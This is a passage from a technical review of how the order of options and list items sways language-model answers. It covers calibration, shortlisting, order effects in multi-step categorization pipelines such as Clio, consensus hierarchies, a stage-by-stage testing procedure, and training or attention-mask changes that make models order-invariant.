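AnyJev uses an even simpler estimate that needs no reordering. It averages the model's answers over many questions and treats any position that gets more than its share as favored. In its own tests, adding this correction to the rotations raised accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% on the banking requests and from 66.8% to 67.5% on the newsgroup posts. But the correction assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly across positions. If 70% of the reports are about protests and PROTEST always comes first, the model should choose the first position often, and the correction would penalize those correct answers.

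A noisy estimate can also make a good ensemble less accurate. On MASSIVE with 60 options, Liu and colleagues found that adding AnyJev's correction to the rotations increased the accuracy drop from 3.9 to 11.7 points. The estimate relied on only a few questions per option, and pooling it over all the orders fixed the problem. This kind of correction suits short lists, many questions and a model with a strong, constant preference for one position or letter.

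### Scoring options alone, then comparing a shortlist

A pipeline can avoid list order by showing the model each option separately. But when Hanna and Feng had models score each option alone, from 0 to 100, the models often gave two options the same score. On MMLU, the tie-breaking rule decided whether the answer was right for 4.9% of the questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and for 21.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. Separate scoring also keeps the model from comparing near-duplicates directly.

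Hanna and Feng also tried hiding the options until the model had answered in its own words. A second call then matched the answer to an option. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the any-flip rate on MMLU from 20.3% to 12.6% without a clear change in accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B, the flip rate barely changed and accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, combines both ways of judging. It asks the model about each option separately and turns the yes and no probabilities into a share for each option. It then keeps the top options that together hold at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three. It sorts these by score, shows the model every rotation of the sorted list and averages the results. The original order of the options doesn't affect any step.

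The team based the method on a study of which options are involved when answers flip. In questions with 20 options, at least one of the two answers in a flip was among the model's top three options more than 90% of the time. The order of the other options also mattered. Moving only the top three changed 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and moving only the other 17, while the top three kept their places and letters, changed 15.3%. Options that the model had practically ruled out still influenced its choice among the rest, which is a reason to delete them before the final comparison.

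The table gives averages over five benchmarks with 3 to 20 options. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed after one shuffle.

| Model | Accuracy: one call | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: Runoff | Flips: one call | Flips: rotation | Flips: Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
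| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The last two services can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, which sometimes changes the shortlist. This explains the few flips that remain.

Runoff's main weakness is that the right answer may not make the shortlist. With Qwen3-8B, the right answer made it for 90% of the questions. The loss is largest on reasoning questions, which are hard to judge one option at a time. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with rotation.

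Liu and colleagues confirmed that shortlisting removes order sensitivity. With their model, the accuracy drop was 0 and average accuracy was 68.5%, slightly above the baseline. But the method used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single call. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that Runoff was about four times as fast as rotation on banking requests with 20 options (77 ms against 308 ms on Qwen3-8B).

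The difference arises partly because the comparison is with rotation, which is itself slow, and partly because the shortlists differ in length. Qwen3-8B kept 3.5 options on average. The smaller model that Liu and colleagues used needed about 98 calls per question on CLINC150, so it kept about 97 of the 151 options. Its median response took 2.8 seconds, compared with 41 ms for a single call. Shortlisting is fast only if the model can confidently rule out most options one at a time, so a team should check how long its shortlists are before adopting the method.

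Huang and colleagues also used Runoff inside an agent that operates a computer by choosing what to click. With the larger of two models, the agent completed 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21, and with the smaller one it completed 14 instead of 9. The team ran each version only once, so some of the gain could be luck.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Asking a question again with the items in a different order can also help identify unreliable answers. *Maya a1* reports that its base model was right on 41.6% of the questions whose answers changed with the order and on 78.6% of the others. For Maya-v1, the figures were 43.7% and 89.6%. Software can therefore ask each question in two orders and send it to a person or a stronger model if the answers differ.

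Trying only two option orders misses many unstable questions, especially when the list is long. In the same test, two orders revealed 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. Four orders revealed 92% of the unstable five-option questions and 82% of the twelve-option ones.

The second call should use a different order, ideally the reverse. In the example of the 1,000 reports, the model picks the first category listed 80% of the time. Repeating the same prompt gives different labels for 32% of the reports. Swapping PROTEST and THREATEN in the second prompt raises this to 68%, because picking the first category both times now gives different labels.

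## How multi-step pipelines spread order effects and limit them

Voting over several orders can make a single answer less sensitive to order. In a pipeline, that answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a change caused by order in an early step can affect every later step.

### The first cluster shapes the topic list

*Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* builds a list of topics for political ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram in October 2024, just before the US presidential election. A clustering program sorted 4,510 of the 8,047 ads into 73 clusters. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters then read the five most typical ads from each cluster, one cluster at a time.

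As in TopicGPT, the list of topics grows as the model reads. For each cluster after the first, the model gives a yes or no answer on whether an existing topic fits the ads, and writes a new topic if the answer is no. Once the list is complete, the model sees every cluster again in a second pass and chooses one topic for each.

Suppose there are only three clusters, with ads about border patrol budgets, a path to citizenship, and police budgets.

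| Step | Border ads first | Citizenship ads first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Border ads: new topic "border security" | Citizenship ads: new topic "immigration" |
| 2 | Citizenship ads: no fit, new topic "immigration" | Border ads: "immigration" fits |
| 3 | Police ads: no fit, new topic "crime" | Police ads: no fit, new topic "crime" |
| Length of the list | 3 topics | 2 topics |

The second pass can undo some of this by leaving an extra topic unused, but it can't add a missing one. With the longer list, the model may put the border ads under "immigration", which makes the groups the same in both orders and leaves "border security" empty. With the shorter list, it can't choose "border security" because that topic isn't on the list.

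The real run produced 15 topics, including a leftover of this kind, "border security". The second pass put no clusters there and three under "immigration". The list also has "voting rights" (13 clusters), "voting" (4) and "election integrity" (3), so the model added near-duplicates even though it saw the earlier topics. One run cannot show whether another order would have avoided them. The study calls the order of the clusters "fixed but otherwise arbitrary" and leaves robustness to it for future work.

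A test comparing five runs on one order with five on different orders would have taken only about 1,600 short calls, since the two passes need about 160 per run. The model ran on the researchers' own hardware without a graphics card.

The benefit of showing the model its earlier topics is also uncertain. Two annotators rated labels for ten ads. They picked the pipeline's label as best 12 times out of 20, compared with 5 times for labels the same model wrote without seeing the others. But the average ratings were almost the same, 2.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

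### Small losses at every step

An agent that books a flight or fills in a form on a website makes a series of choices, each from a list of possible actions. Liu and colleagues tested their ten decision models on 190 web tasks with at least five steps. For Mammoth 27B, the most robust model in their other tests, worst-case success was 88.8% of average success at step 1 and 53.8% by step 5. For eight of the ten models, it was less than half of the average by step 5.

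They also measured how often two orders of the options led a model along different paths. By step 10, the rate was above 50% for nine models and 46.6% for the most stable one.

Repeating the first step's loss at every later step explains most of the decline. If every step independently kept 88.8%, five steps would keep 0.888⁵, or 55%. By the same calculation, even a model that changes its choice at only 6% of steps will have left its original path by step 10 in about 46% of tasks.

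A wrong click affects one task, but in a pipeline that builds categories, a change to the category list affects every item the model later sorts.

### Clio's hierarchy builder

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, and k-means groups the summaries by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Claude then names each group after reading 50 summaries from it and 50 similar ones from outside it. A large dataset can have thousands of these base clusters, which Clio arranges in a hierarchy from the bottom up.

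| Step | What Clio does | Order of the list that Claude reads |
|---|---|---|
| Embed | Turns each cluster's name and description into 768 numbers | No list |
| Form neighborhoods | Uses k-means to group similar clusters, about 40 in each group | No list |
| Propose parents | Has Claude suggest broader categories for one neighborhood, including some of the nearest clusters outside it | No shuffle mentioned |
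| Remove duplicates | Has Claude merge the suggestions from all neighborhoods into one list | No shuffle mentioned |
| Assign | Has Claude choose a parent for each cluster | Shuffled |
| Rename | Has Claude write a new name and description for each parent, based on the clusters it received | No shuffle mentioned |

The parents then become the clusters for the next round, and the process repeats until only the desired number of top-level categories remains.

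Tamkin and colleagues shuffle the list of parents so that its order does not bias the assignments. They report no measurement of that bias, so it is unclear how much the shuffle achieves. Shuffling a list evens out order effects in the totals but does not make single decisions more reliable, and here each decision moves a whole cluster of conversations.

The other three lists could matter as much. When Claude removes duplicates, it may keep one of the suggested names or write a new one. If the software joins the suggestions neighborhood by neighborhood, their order depends on the arbitrary numbers k-means gave the neighborhoods, and the first of several similar names may have an advantage.

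Renaming produces a short summary of a list, and summaries can lean toward whatever comes first. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one for, one against and one neutral), with each set presented in all six orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to the first article, whatever its stance, while the second and third positions did not differ. Clio's lists are longer and its items are a sentence or two, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

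A changed name can also affect higher levels of the hierarchy. Clio embeds the new names and descriptions at the start of the next round, so they influence which clusters share a neighborhood and therefore which categories Claude proposes together.

Some parts of the design limit order effects. K-means forms the neighborhoods without reading a list in sequence. Because assignment is a separate step, a cluster can go to a parent that Claude proposed for a different neighborhood. Renaming corrects parent names that no longer fit their contents.

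Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole Clio system on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right high-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio categorizes accurately, but it doesn't show whether a second run with the lists in a different order would have found the same categories.

### A published hierarchy of AI values

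Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used nearly the same method to organize 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in conversations, such as "historical accuracy" and "healthy boundaries". They grouped the values into 266 groups at the first level, 26 at the second and 5 at the top. They also randomized the assignment step to avoid order bias, reviewed every group by hand, and rewrote unclear or inaccurate names and descriptions.

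The method sets a target size for each level by shrinking the number of groups by the same factor each time:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of groups at level l, and L is the number of levels, counting the original values as one. With 3,307 values, 5 top-level groups and 4 levels, the factor is 0.115, which gives targets of about 380, 44 and 5. The actual counts for the first two were 266 and 26, or 70% and 60% of the targets. Clio's prompts allow from half to one and a half times the target, so the model has a lot of influence over how many categories exist, and the order of the list it reads could affect that number.

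Order may matter most near the top of the hierarchy. Each neighborhood holds about 40 clusters, so all 26 second-level groups would fit into a single prompt, and the proposals for the top-level categories may have come from one list in one order.

The published percentages depend on those last assignments. Practical values make up 31.4% of all the values Claude expressed, epistemic values 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%. An average second-level group holds about 3.8%. If another run had moved one average group from epistemic to social, epistemic values would have dropped to third place. Practical and epistemic values together would have made up 49.8%, contradicting the finding that they make up over half. Nothing suggests this happened, but a human reviewer would not notice it, because both versions could look sensible.

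### Other ways to build a hierarchy

*OpenNovelty* avoids long chains by writing its whole hierarchy of 50 papers in one call. Its software then repairs duplicate and missing entries and removes any papers the model invented. If the hierarchy is still invalid after one round of repair, the system marks it for review instead of hiding the problem in an "unassigned" category.

This design has only one list to shuffle, so it is the easiest to test. But the model can commit early to a way of dividing the papers, and the repair keeps that division because it only adds papers to categories that already exist. The method also can't handle more items than fit in one prompt.

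*Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies* (2025) argues that errors in a single pass can corrupt the entire tree, so it uses one model to build upward one level at a time and a second to check each level for missing items, items with two parents and invented entries. If the second model finds any, the first tries again. These checks catch such errors before the next level builds on them, but they can't detect order sensitivity, since different input orders can produce different hierarchies that all pass.

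Another approach is to let a clustering program decide the structure before the model reads anything. In *SC-Taxo* (Cai, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a program groups the papers into a tree of clusters, and a language model separately extracts concepts from the abstracts. The software keeps a concept only if its papers are concentrated in a few clusters, then uses the remaining concepts to label the tree. The main grouping therefore doesn't depend on the order in which a model reads the papers. Order can still affect the names and a later step in which the model sees a category's existing subtopics and adds missing ones.

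The gain in stability may come with lower quality. In tests by Nakashima and colleagues, CLIMB, which also clusters first, varied less between reruns than TnT-LLM and scored higher for structure. But when Tamkin and colleagues tried two standard programs for building Clio's hierarchy, they found the results worse than those of the Claude-based method. Clustering programs can also leave out many items, as happened with almost half of the political ads.

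### Step-by-step building at scale

The best evidence for step-by-step building comes from the customer support company Zendesk. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes a system that sorts support tickets in batches of 15. For each ticket, the software looks up the five most similar labels in a growing pool, so the model sees at most 75 labels per batch. The model can reuse one of them, write a new one or mark the ticket as noise. The software merges a new label into an existing one if their meanings are nearly the same.

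The team ran the system on six public datasets with the items in three shuffled orders. The standard deviation of its NMI with the correct groups was typically less than 1 point (on a scale of 0 to 100), and about 3 points on the two hardest datasets. On 4,000 tickets from each of four companies, the deviation of the ARI was 0.009.

This stability may come from how the system schedules batches. It starts with one batch at a time and gradually runs more in parallel, so the common topics are in the pool before most tickets arrive. Later batches mostly reuse those topics, and the number of new labels falls sharply within the first few thousand tickets.

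These figures measure the quality of the runs but not how closely the runs agree with each other. On the support tickets, the combined ARI with the reference labels was 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the clustering program that the system replaced. As in the TopicGPT test, runs of about equal quality could still have produced quite different topic lists.

Three features could also let an order effect last. The model assigns each ticket only once, so an early ticket isn't reassigned when a better label appears. Up to 15 batches run at the same time, so the labels available to a batch depend on which others have finished, and therefore partly on server speed. Each week's run starts with the previous week's labels, which keeps topic names stable but may also preserve an accident of ordering from the first run.

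### Reading the parts separately

A pipeline can prevent early passages from influencing later ones by processing each passage separately and merging the results. *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) compared this method with two alternatives on 82 interviews about privacy in workplace surveys. Six models, from 1 billion parameters up to ChatGPT 5.2, extracted themes in three ways: from the whole transcript at once, from consecutive chunks with earlier results in the prompt, and from chunks processed separately. Two researchers had agreed on a reference list of themes.

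| Measure | Whole transcript | Chunks in sequence | Separate chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themes missed, Llama 1B | 36.8% | 23.5% | 5.9% |
| Themes missed, ChatGPT 5.2 | 22.8% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Share of themes from early chunks, ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Overlap between five runs, average | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Both chunked versions used the same merging procedure, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The software links claims with similar meanings and treats each connected set as one group, so the order of the claims doesn't affect the grouping. A model then writes a definition for each group.

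The evidence is still indirect, because Adeseye and colleagues did not rerun the chunks in a different order. The share of themes from early chunks is also hard to interpret. The paper gives the first 20% of chunks as an example of "early". If the team used that definition, an even spread would give 0.20, so the sequential version was close to neutral and the separate version drew too little from the early chunks. The results are also unusually good and need replication before anyone relies on their exact size. The separate version agreed with the reference list more closely (0.88) than the two researchers had agreed with each other about which themes were present (0.84).

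Reading chunks separately has a drawback that the figures don't measure. The model identifies each chunk's themes without seeing the other chunks, so it may describe one idea in several ways, and the merging step has to recognize those descriptions as the same idea.

### Combining several hierarchies

Majority voting doesn't work for hierarchies or rankings because they vary too much. Two hierarchies of 50 papers, for example, are almost never identical. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about model-generated diagrams, noting that ordinary voting assumes simple outputs such as labels or numbers.

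A solution is to count pairs of items. For R runs, each with the input in a different order, let

S_ij = (number of runs in which items i and j share a parent) / R

The count ignores parent names, so it isn't affected if one run uses "Money" and another uses "Finances". *SAGE-Loop* (2026) points out that it also works when the runs have different numbers of groups. Suppose five runs sort five codes from interviews.

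| Run | Categories |
|---|---|
| 1 | Money (rent, debts, wages), Work (shifts), Health (illness) |
| 2 | Bills (rent, debts), Job (wages, shifts), Health (illness) |
| 3 | Household (rent, debts), Work (wages, shifts), Sickness (illness) |
| 4 | Housing (rent), Finances (debts, wages), Hours (shifts), Health (illness) |
| 5 | Expenses (rent, debts), Work and health (wages, shifts, illness) |

Rent and debts share a parent in four runs, so S is 0.8. S is 0.6 for wages and shifts, and 0.4 for debts and wages. Rent and wages, wages and illness, and shifts and illness each get 0.2, and the other pairs get 0.

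The software then treats 1 − S as the distance between two items and passes the distances to an ordinary clustering program. *Qlustering for Data Clustering via Network-Based Quantum Transport* (2026) follows this procedure with ten runs of its own clustering method. At each step, the clustering program joins the two groups with the smallest average distance. Here it joins rent and debts at 0.2, then wages and shifts at 0.4. The next merger would be at 0.8, meaning few runs supported it. Stopping at 0.5 gives three groups: rent and debts, wages and shifts, and illness. Only two of the five runs produced exactly this grouping, so a vote on whole groupings would not have found a majority.

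*SAGE-Loop* discards invalid runs, such as those that put everything in one group, before counting. It chooses the number of groups either by a vote among the runs or from the pattern of the pair counts.

If a hierarchy has several levels, the software can count the pairs at each level and add the counts, so it treats two items that share a subcategory as closer than two that share only a top-level category. *Learning Representations from Dendrograms* (2018) similarly adds up pair tables from several trees.

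Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees use a stricter method that keeps only the groups that appear in more than half of the trees. The result is always a valid tree, because any two of these groups must appear together in at least one of the original trees, where they are either separate or one is inside the other. In the example, rent and debts form a group of their own in three of the five runs, so the method keeps that group. It drops the group of wages and shifts, which appears in only two runs, even though the two codes share a parent in three.

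*Structural Inference of Hierarchies in Networks* applied this method to many possible hierarchies of a karate club's members and of college sports teams. The main split in the club survived, but much of the fine structure disappeared. For the teams, the consensus kept the groupings into conferences but lost the relationships between individual teams. Such a consensus tends to lose detail at the lower levels, where the hierarchies disagree most.

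Researchers have also combined categories written by language models. In *HalluPeer* (2026), three models each wrote a hierarchy of errors that can occur in peer reviews. The software used Qwen3-32B's tree as the main one and kept a category only if another tree had one with a very similar name and description. The choice of the main tree matters because the software leaves out any category that only the other two models found. Human experts then checked the result. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) treats six runs equally. It matches similar themes across runs, keeps those that appear in at least half, and scores each by the share of runs that contain it, such as 83% for five of six.

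One of these projects varied the model and the other varied the random seed, so neither tested input order. No published test seems to show that a consensus of hierarchies written by language models changes less than a single hierarchy when the input is reordered. But this is plausible, because combining single answers from more orders did make the result more stable.

A consensus can also hide a real choice between ways of sorting the items. Suppose the items are a red bird, a blue bird, a red fish and a blue fish, and half of the runs sort them by color and half by species. Each animal then shares a parent category with each of two others in half of the runs, so the pair counts favor neither way of sorting. A pipeline can avoid this by specifying the criterion in the prompt or by keeping the single run that agrees best with the others. The consensus also has no category names, so a model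 has to write them from a shuffled list of each group's members.

### Checking a pipeline stage by stage

No study seems to have tested a complete procedure for finding order effects in a pipeline. The procedure below combines the checks from the works above.

1. **Find the lists.** For every prompt, write down which lists it contains, what set their order and whether that order carries information. In Clio's hierarchy builder, this would turn up the three lists with no mention of a shuffle.

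2. **Rerun the pipeline unchanged.** Do this at least five times and save the output of every stage. Identical runs can differ a great deal. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a model grouped the same set of texts five times, and the runs agreed with an ARI of only 0.515 on one dataset and 0.412 on another. After a shuffle, an ARI of 0.5 would therefore say nothing about order in that pipeline.

3. **Shuffle one list at a time.** Feed the stage its saved input in five new orders, leaving everything before it fixed, and compare its output with that of five repeats on one order. This locates the stage where the effect begins. For the electoral ads, a tester would shuffle the 73 clusters for the first pass, and separately shuffle the finished topic list for the second.

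4. **Replace a stage with a fixed answer.** Xu and colleagues did this when they supplied the correct topics. Without correct topics, a tester can supply one saved list to every run. If the final groups then agree, the differences came from the topics.

5. **Compare the runs with each other as well as with any correct answer.** Report the ARI at each level, the number of categories and the size of the largest one. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) warns that a model could be perfectly consistent by putting every item in one group. It checked its own grouping of mathematical proofs by showing the model only some of the proofs, and the two groupings agreed on about 88% of pairs. That figure is the plain Rand index, so it can't be compared with an ARI.

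6. **Decide whether the difference is real.** Choose one run as a reference, and measure how well five further runs on the same order and five on new orders agree with it. If order has no effect, the chance that all five reordered runs agree less than all five repeats is 1 in 252. A less clear-cut result calls for more runs. Testing several stages raises the chance of a false alarm, and a second reference order guards against an unusual first one.

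7. **Change the stage where the effect begins.** For an assignment step, shuffle the list for each item and ask again in another order when the item is important. For a step that writes categories, sort the input by a fixed rule, add a second pass over the finished list, or combine several runs. A structural check such as the one in *OpenNovelty* belongs after each of these steps, because a missing item at one level is missing from all the levels above.

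8. **Test the whole pipeline again.** Use orders that played no part in choosing the changes, and vary all the lists at once, since two small effects can add up. Items that still move between categories should go to a person, and the published result should list them as uncertain.

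## Training and redesigning models to ignore order

The remedies described so far leave the model unchanged. People who have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also train it to give similar answers when a list is reordered, which reduces order effects. Alternatively, they can change how the model processes a list so that it receives no information about the items' order, which can remove order effects from a single prompt.

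### Training on permuted copies

The simplest training method shows the model each example several times, with the items in a new order and the same correct answer each time. Liu and colleagues tried this on their 1.7-billion-parameter decision model. The accuracy drops in the table are averages over all seven datasets.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average accuracy on the three datasets absent from training | Accuracy drop |
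|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (baseline) | 67.9% | 59.5% | 10.4 points |
| Two passes, new order each time | 68.6% | 58.7% | 9.8 points |
| Four passes, new order each time | 67.7% | 57.1% | 9.5 points |
| Four passes, same order each time | 67.1% | 56.9% | 14.2 points |

The last row helps explain why permuted copies did so little. Four passes in one order made the model more order-sensitive, probably because it began to memorize the examples. Four passes in new orders cut the drop by a third compared with four passes in one order, but by less than a point compared with the baseline. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets also fell with every extra pass. On MASSIVE, which has 60 options, four passes in new orders raised the drop from 11.0 to 15.1 points.

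Training on permuted copies can also make a model consistently wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 12, in five of eight orders and answers 15 in the other three. If training leads it to answer 15 in every order, its answers become fully consistent, but its accuracy on the question falls from 63% to 0.

Chu and colleagues saw something similar in three small models. They compared ordinary training on 2,000 questions per dataset with training on eight orders of each question. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B became slightly more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 22.9% to 14.4%. Training on eight orders also repeated each question eight times as often, so memorization may account for part of the drop. They did not run a control like the one in the last row of the table.

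### Rewarding correct answers in every order

Chu and colleagues designed Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO) to improve accuracy and stability together. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to repeat those that score above a baseline.

DGAO puts every question to the model in eight orders. For question j in order i, the reward R_ji is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. R_j is the average reward of question j over its eight orders, and b is the average over all the questions that the model is processing together (the batch). Each answer then gets the score

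advantage = α (R_j − b) + (1 − α) (R_ji − R_j)

R_j − b compares the question with the rest of the batch and is high if the model answers correctly in most orders. R_ji − R_j compares one answer with the other answers to the same question. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Finally, the software rescales the whole batch's scores so that they average 0.

If the model answers one question in a batch of two correctly in all eight orders and the other correctly in four of the eight, the batch average b is 0.75.

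| Answer | R_j − b | R_ji − R_j | Advantage, α = 0.5 | Advantage, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stable question | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Correct, unstable question | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, unstable question | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.3 |

At α = 0.5, which the team used in its main experiments, both correct answers get the same score, although only one belongs to a stable question. This is no accident of the example, because R_j cancels out:

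½ (R_j − b) + ½ (R_ji − R_j) = ½ (R_ji − b)

At this setting, DGAO amounts to ordinary reinforcement of correct answers on permuted prompts, with the batch average as the baseline. It has no separate reward for stability, but consistency can still improve because a model that answers correctly in every order is also stable.

The choice of comparison seems to matter. With α = 0, the method compares answers only within a question, so the model learns nothing from questions it gets right in every order or wrong in every order. On SearchQA, a set of questions with search results, that version made Llama slightly less consistent than ordinary training did (80.3 against 81.2), while α = 0.5 raised consistency to 84.7. At α = 0.8, where stability counts separately, consistency rose to 87.5, but accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.8%, perhaps because training then discourages some correct answers, as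 in the second row of the example.

The next table gives the main results for Llama 3.2 3B. Consistency is the share of a question's eight orders that produce its most common answer, averaged over the questions.

| Task | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: permuted copies | Accuracy: DGAO | Consistency: ordinary | Consistency: permuted copies | Consistency: DGAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 89.5% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
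| Questions on documents (SQuAD v2) | 73.7% | 58.1% | 75.4% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| Questions on search results (SearchQA) | 58.7% | 56.3% | 62.5% | 81.2% | 86.5% | 84.7% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.9% | 14.4% | 23.2% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics (CM17K) | 15.1% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 70.5% | 77.1% | 70.6% |

Across three models and five datasets, DGAO raised accuracy in all 15 cases and consistency in 14. Most of the gains were small, with a median of 0.7 points for accuracy and 0.4 for consistency. Its advantage over training on permuted copies was clearest with longer prompts. On SQuAD v2, with 32 documents instead of the 5 used in training, accuracy was 63.9% with DGAO, 60.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5% with training on permuted copies. DGAO training took about four times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning, but the trained model takes no extra computing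 time to use.

Random orders may seldom include the most harmful ones. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small second network to find the distribution over orders of the worked examples that makes the language model's expected error as large as possible, while training the language model to make that error as small as possible. The second network is discarded after training.

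The work on PEARL began with an experiment on Llama 3 8B, using two to six worked examples per prompt. A search through all the orders found at least one that cut the answer's score to half its usual level or less for more than 50% of the questions in one task and more than 80% in another. Adding examples improved the average score but could lower the worst one, because the number of possible orders grows so fast. The paper reports that PEARL improved both average and worst-case performance on tasks it had not trained on, with gains of 24% to 40% on prompts with more examples and longer text than in training. PEARL searches for bad orders but does not rule them out, so it offers no guarantee against them.

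### Hiding the items from one another

Guaranteeing that a model ignores order requires changing the causal mask and the position information, the two parts of the model through which order enters. The table compares the ordinary layout of the prompt "Choose: offer aid / threaten force. Answer:" with one that treats the two options as a set, assuming that each word is one token. Each token can also attend to itself.

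| Token | Ordinary position | Tokens it can use | Position in the set layout | Tokens it can use in the set layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| offer | 2 | Choose | 2 | Choose |
| aid | 3 | Choose, offer | 3 | Choose, offer |
| threaten | 4 | Choose, offer, aid | 2 | Choose |
| force | 5 | Choose, offer, aid, threaten | 3 | Choose, threaten |
| Answer | 6 | all of the above | 4 | all of the above |

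If "threaten force" is listed first instead, its tokens in the ordinary layout move to positions 2 and 3 and can no longer use "offer aid". In the set layout, they stay at positions 2 and 3 and still use only "Choose". "Answer" then adds up contributions from the same tokens at the same positions, and the order of the terms does not change the sum. Every later token also gets the same input, so the model's probabilities are the same for both orders.

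Both changes are necessary. If the mask hid the options from each other but the positions were numbered as usual, the second option would still have higher position numbers than the first. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about lists of products. If the options shared positions but every token could attend to every other token, the model could not tell "offer aid, threaten force" from "offer force, threaten aid", since both contain the same words at the same positions.

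*Set-LLM* measured what each part of its method contributes by training versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on ARC science questions, where guessing scores 25%. A version with no information about word order scored 32.1%. Giving the options shared positions raised the score to 51.3%, and also hiding them from one another raised it to 57.8%.

### From set-based prompting to Set-LLM

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, proved that the two changes make a transformer's output independent of the order of the marked items. They call the method set-based prompting and applied it to trained models without further training. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, most models' accuracy stayed between their scores with the options in normal and reversed order. The newest models they tested did less well. On MMLU, Llama 3 models were about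 as accurate with set-based prompting as with the worst of the 24 possible orders of the options.

A later test was much less favorable. *RoToR* gave Llama 3.1 8B questions along with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, with a range where the share varied with the position of that document.

| Documents | Ordinary model | Set-based prompting | RoToR's own method |
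|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2–54.7% | 42.5% | 61.4–61.6% |
| 20 | 51.0–54.8% | 26.3% | 59.6–61.4% |
| 30 | 51.5–55.6% | 14.1% | 59.0–59.5% |

Set-based prompting produced the same output regardless of document order, but it was nearly useless with 30 documents. Ordinary training text never gives thirty tokens the same position, and this mismatch between training and prompt gets worse as the list grows.

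Putting letters or numbers in front of the options breaks the guarantee, which covers only items whose text stays the same. If "threaten force" changes from option B to option A, its text has changed. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore removed the labels and compared how probable the model found the text of each option. Labels may be why the score for set-based prompting still changed slightly in RoToR's test on MMLU, from 31.1% in the original order to 33.0% in reverse. Numbering the categories in an assignment prompt would break the guarantee in the same way.

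One remedy for the mismatch with ordinary text is to train the model on the set layout. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU questions and tested it on two other question sets. The usual training objective, which raises the probability of the correct answer, made the results worse. With an objective that also requires the correct answer to beat the best wrong one by a margin, the model answered more questions correctly under the set layout than the original model had answered correctly in at least one of two orders.

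Set-LLM, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, goes further by dropping the causal mask for the whole prompt, so that tokens can also use later tokens, except those in other items of the same set. The team trained versions of five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of four multiple-choice datasets. On ARC, the ordinary fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on average, but only 26.9% correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 65.0% in any order. A majority vote over the ordinary model's answers in all 24 orders scored about 60% and took 24 times the computation. Across models and datasets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases and the majority vote in 16.

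The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Reordering the items changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and in the 16-bit formats many models use, the rounding differences can build up from layer to layer. Set-LLM trained in 16 bits but ran its tests in 32 bits and found no inconsistencies in them. The higher precision requires more compute per call. Rounding may also explain why RoToR's results in the table above vary slightly. An exactly invariant method would give the same figure across each row.

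### RoToR and Selective Routing

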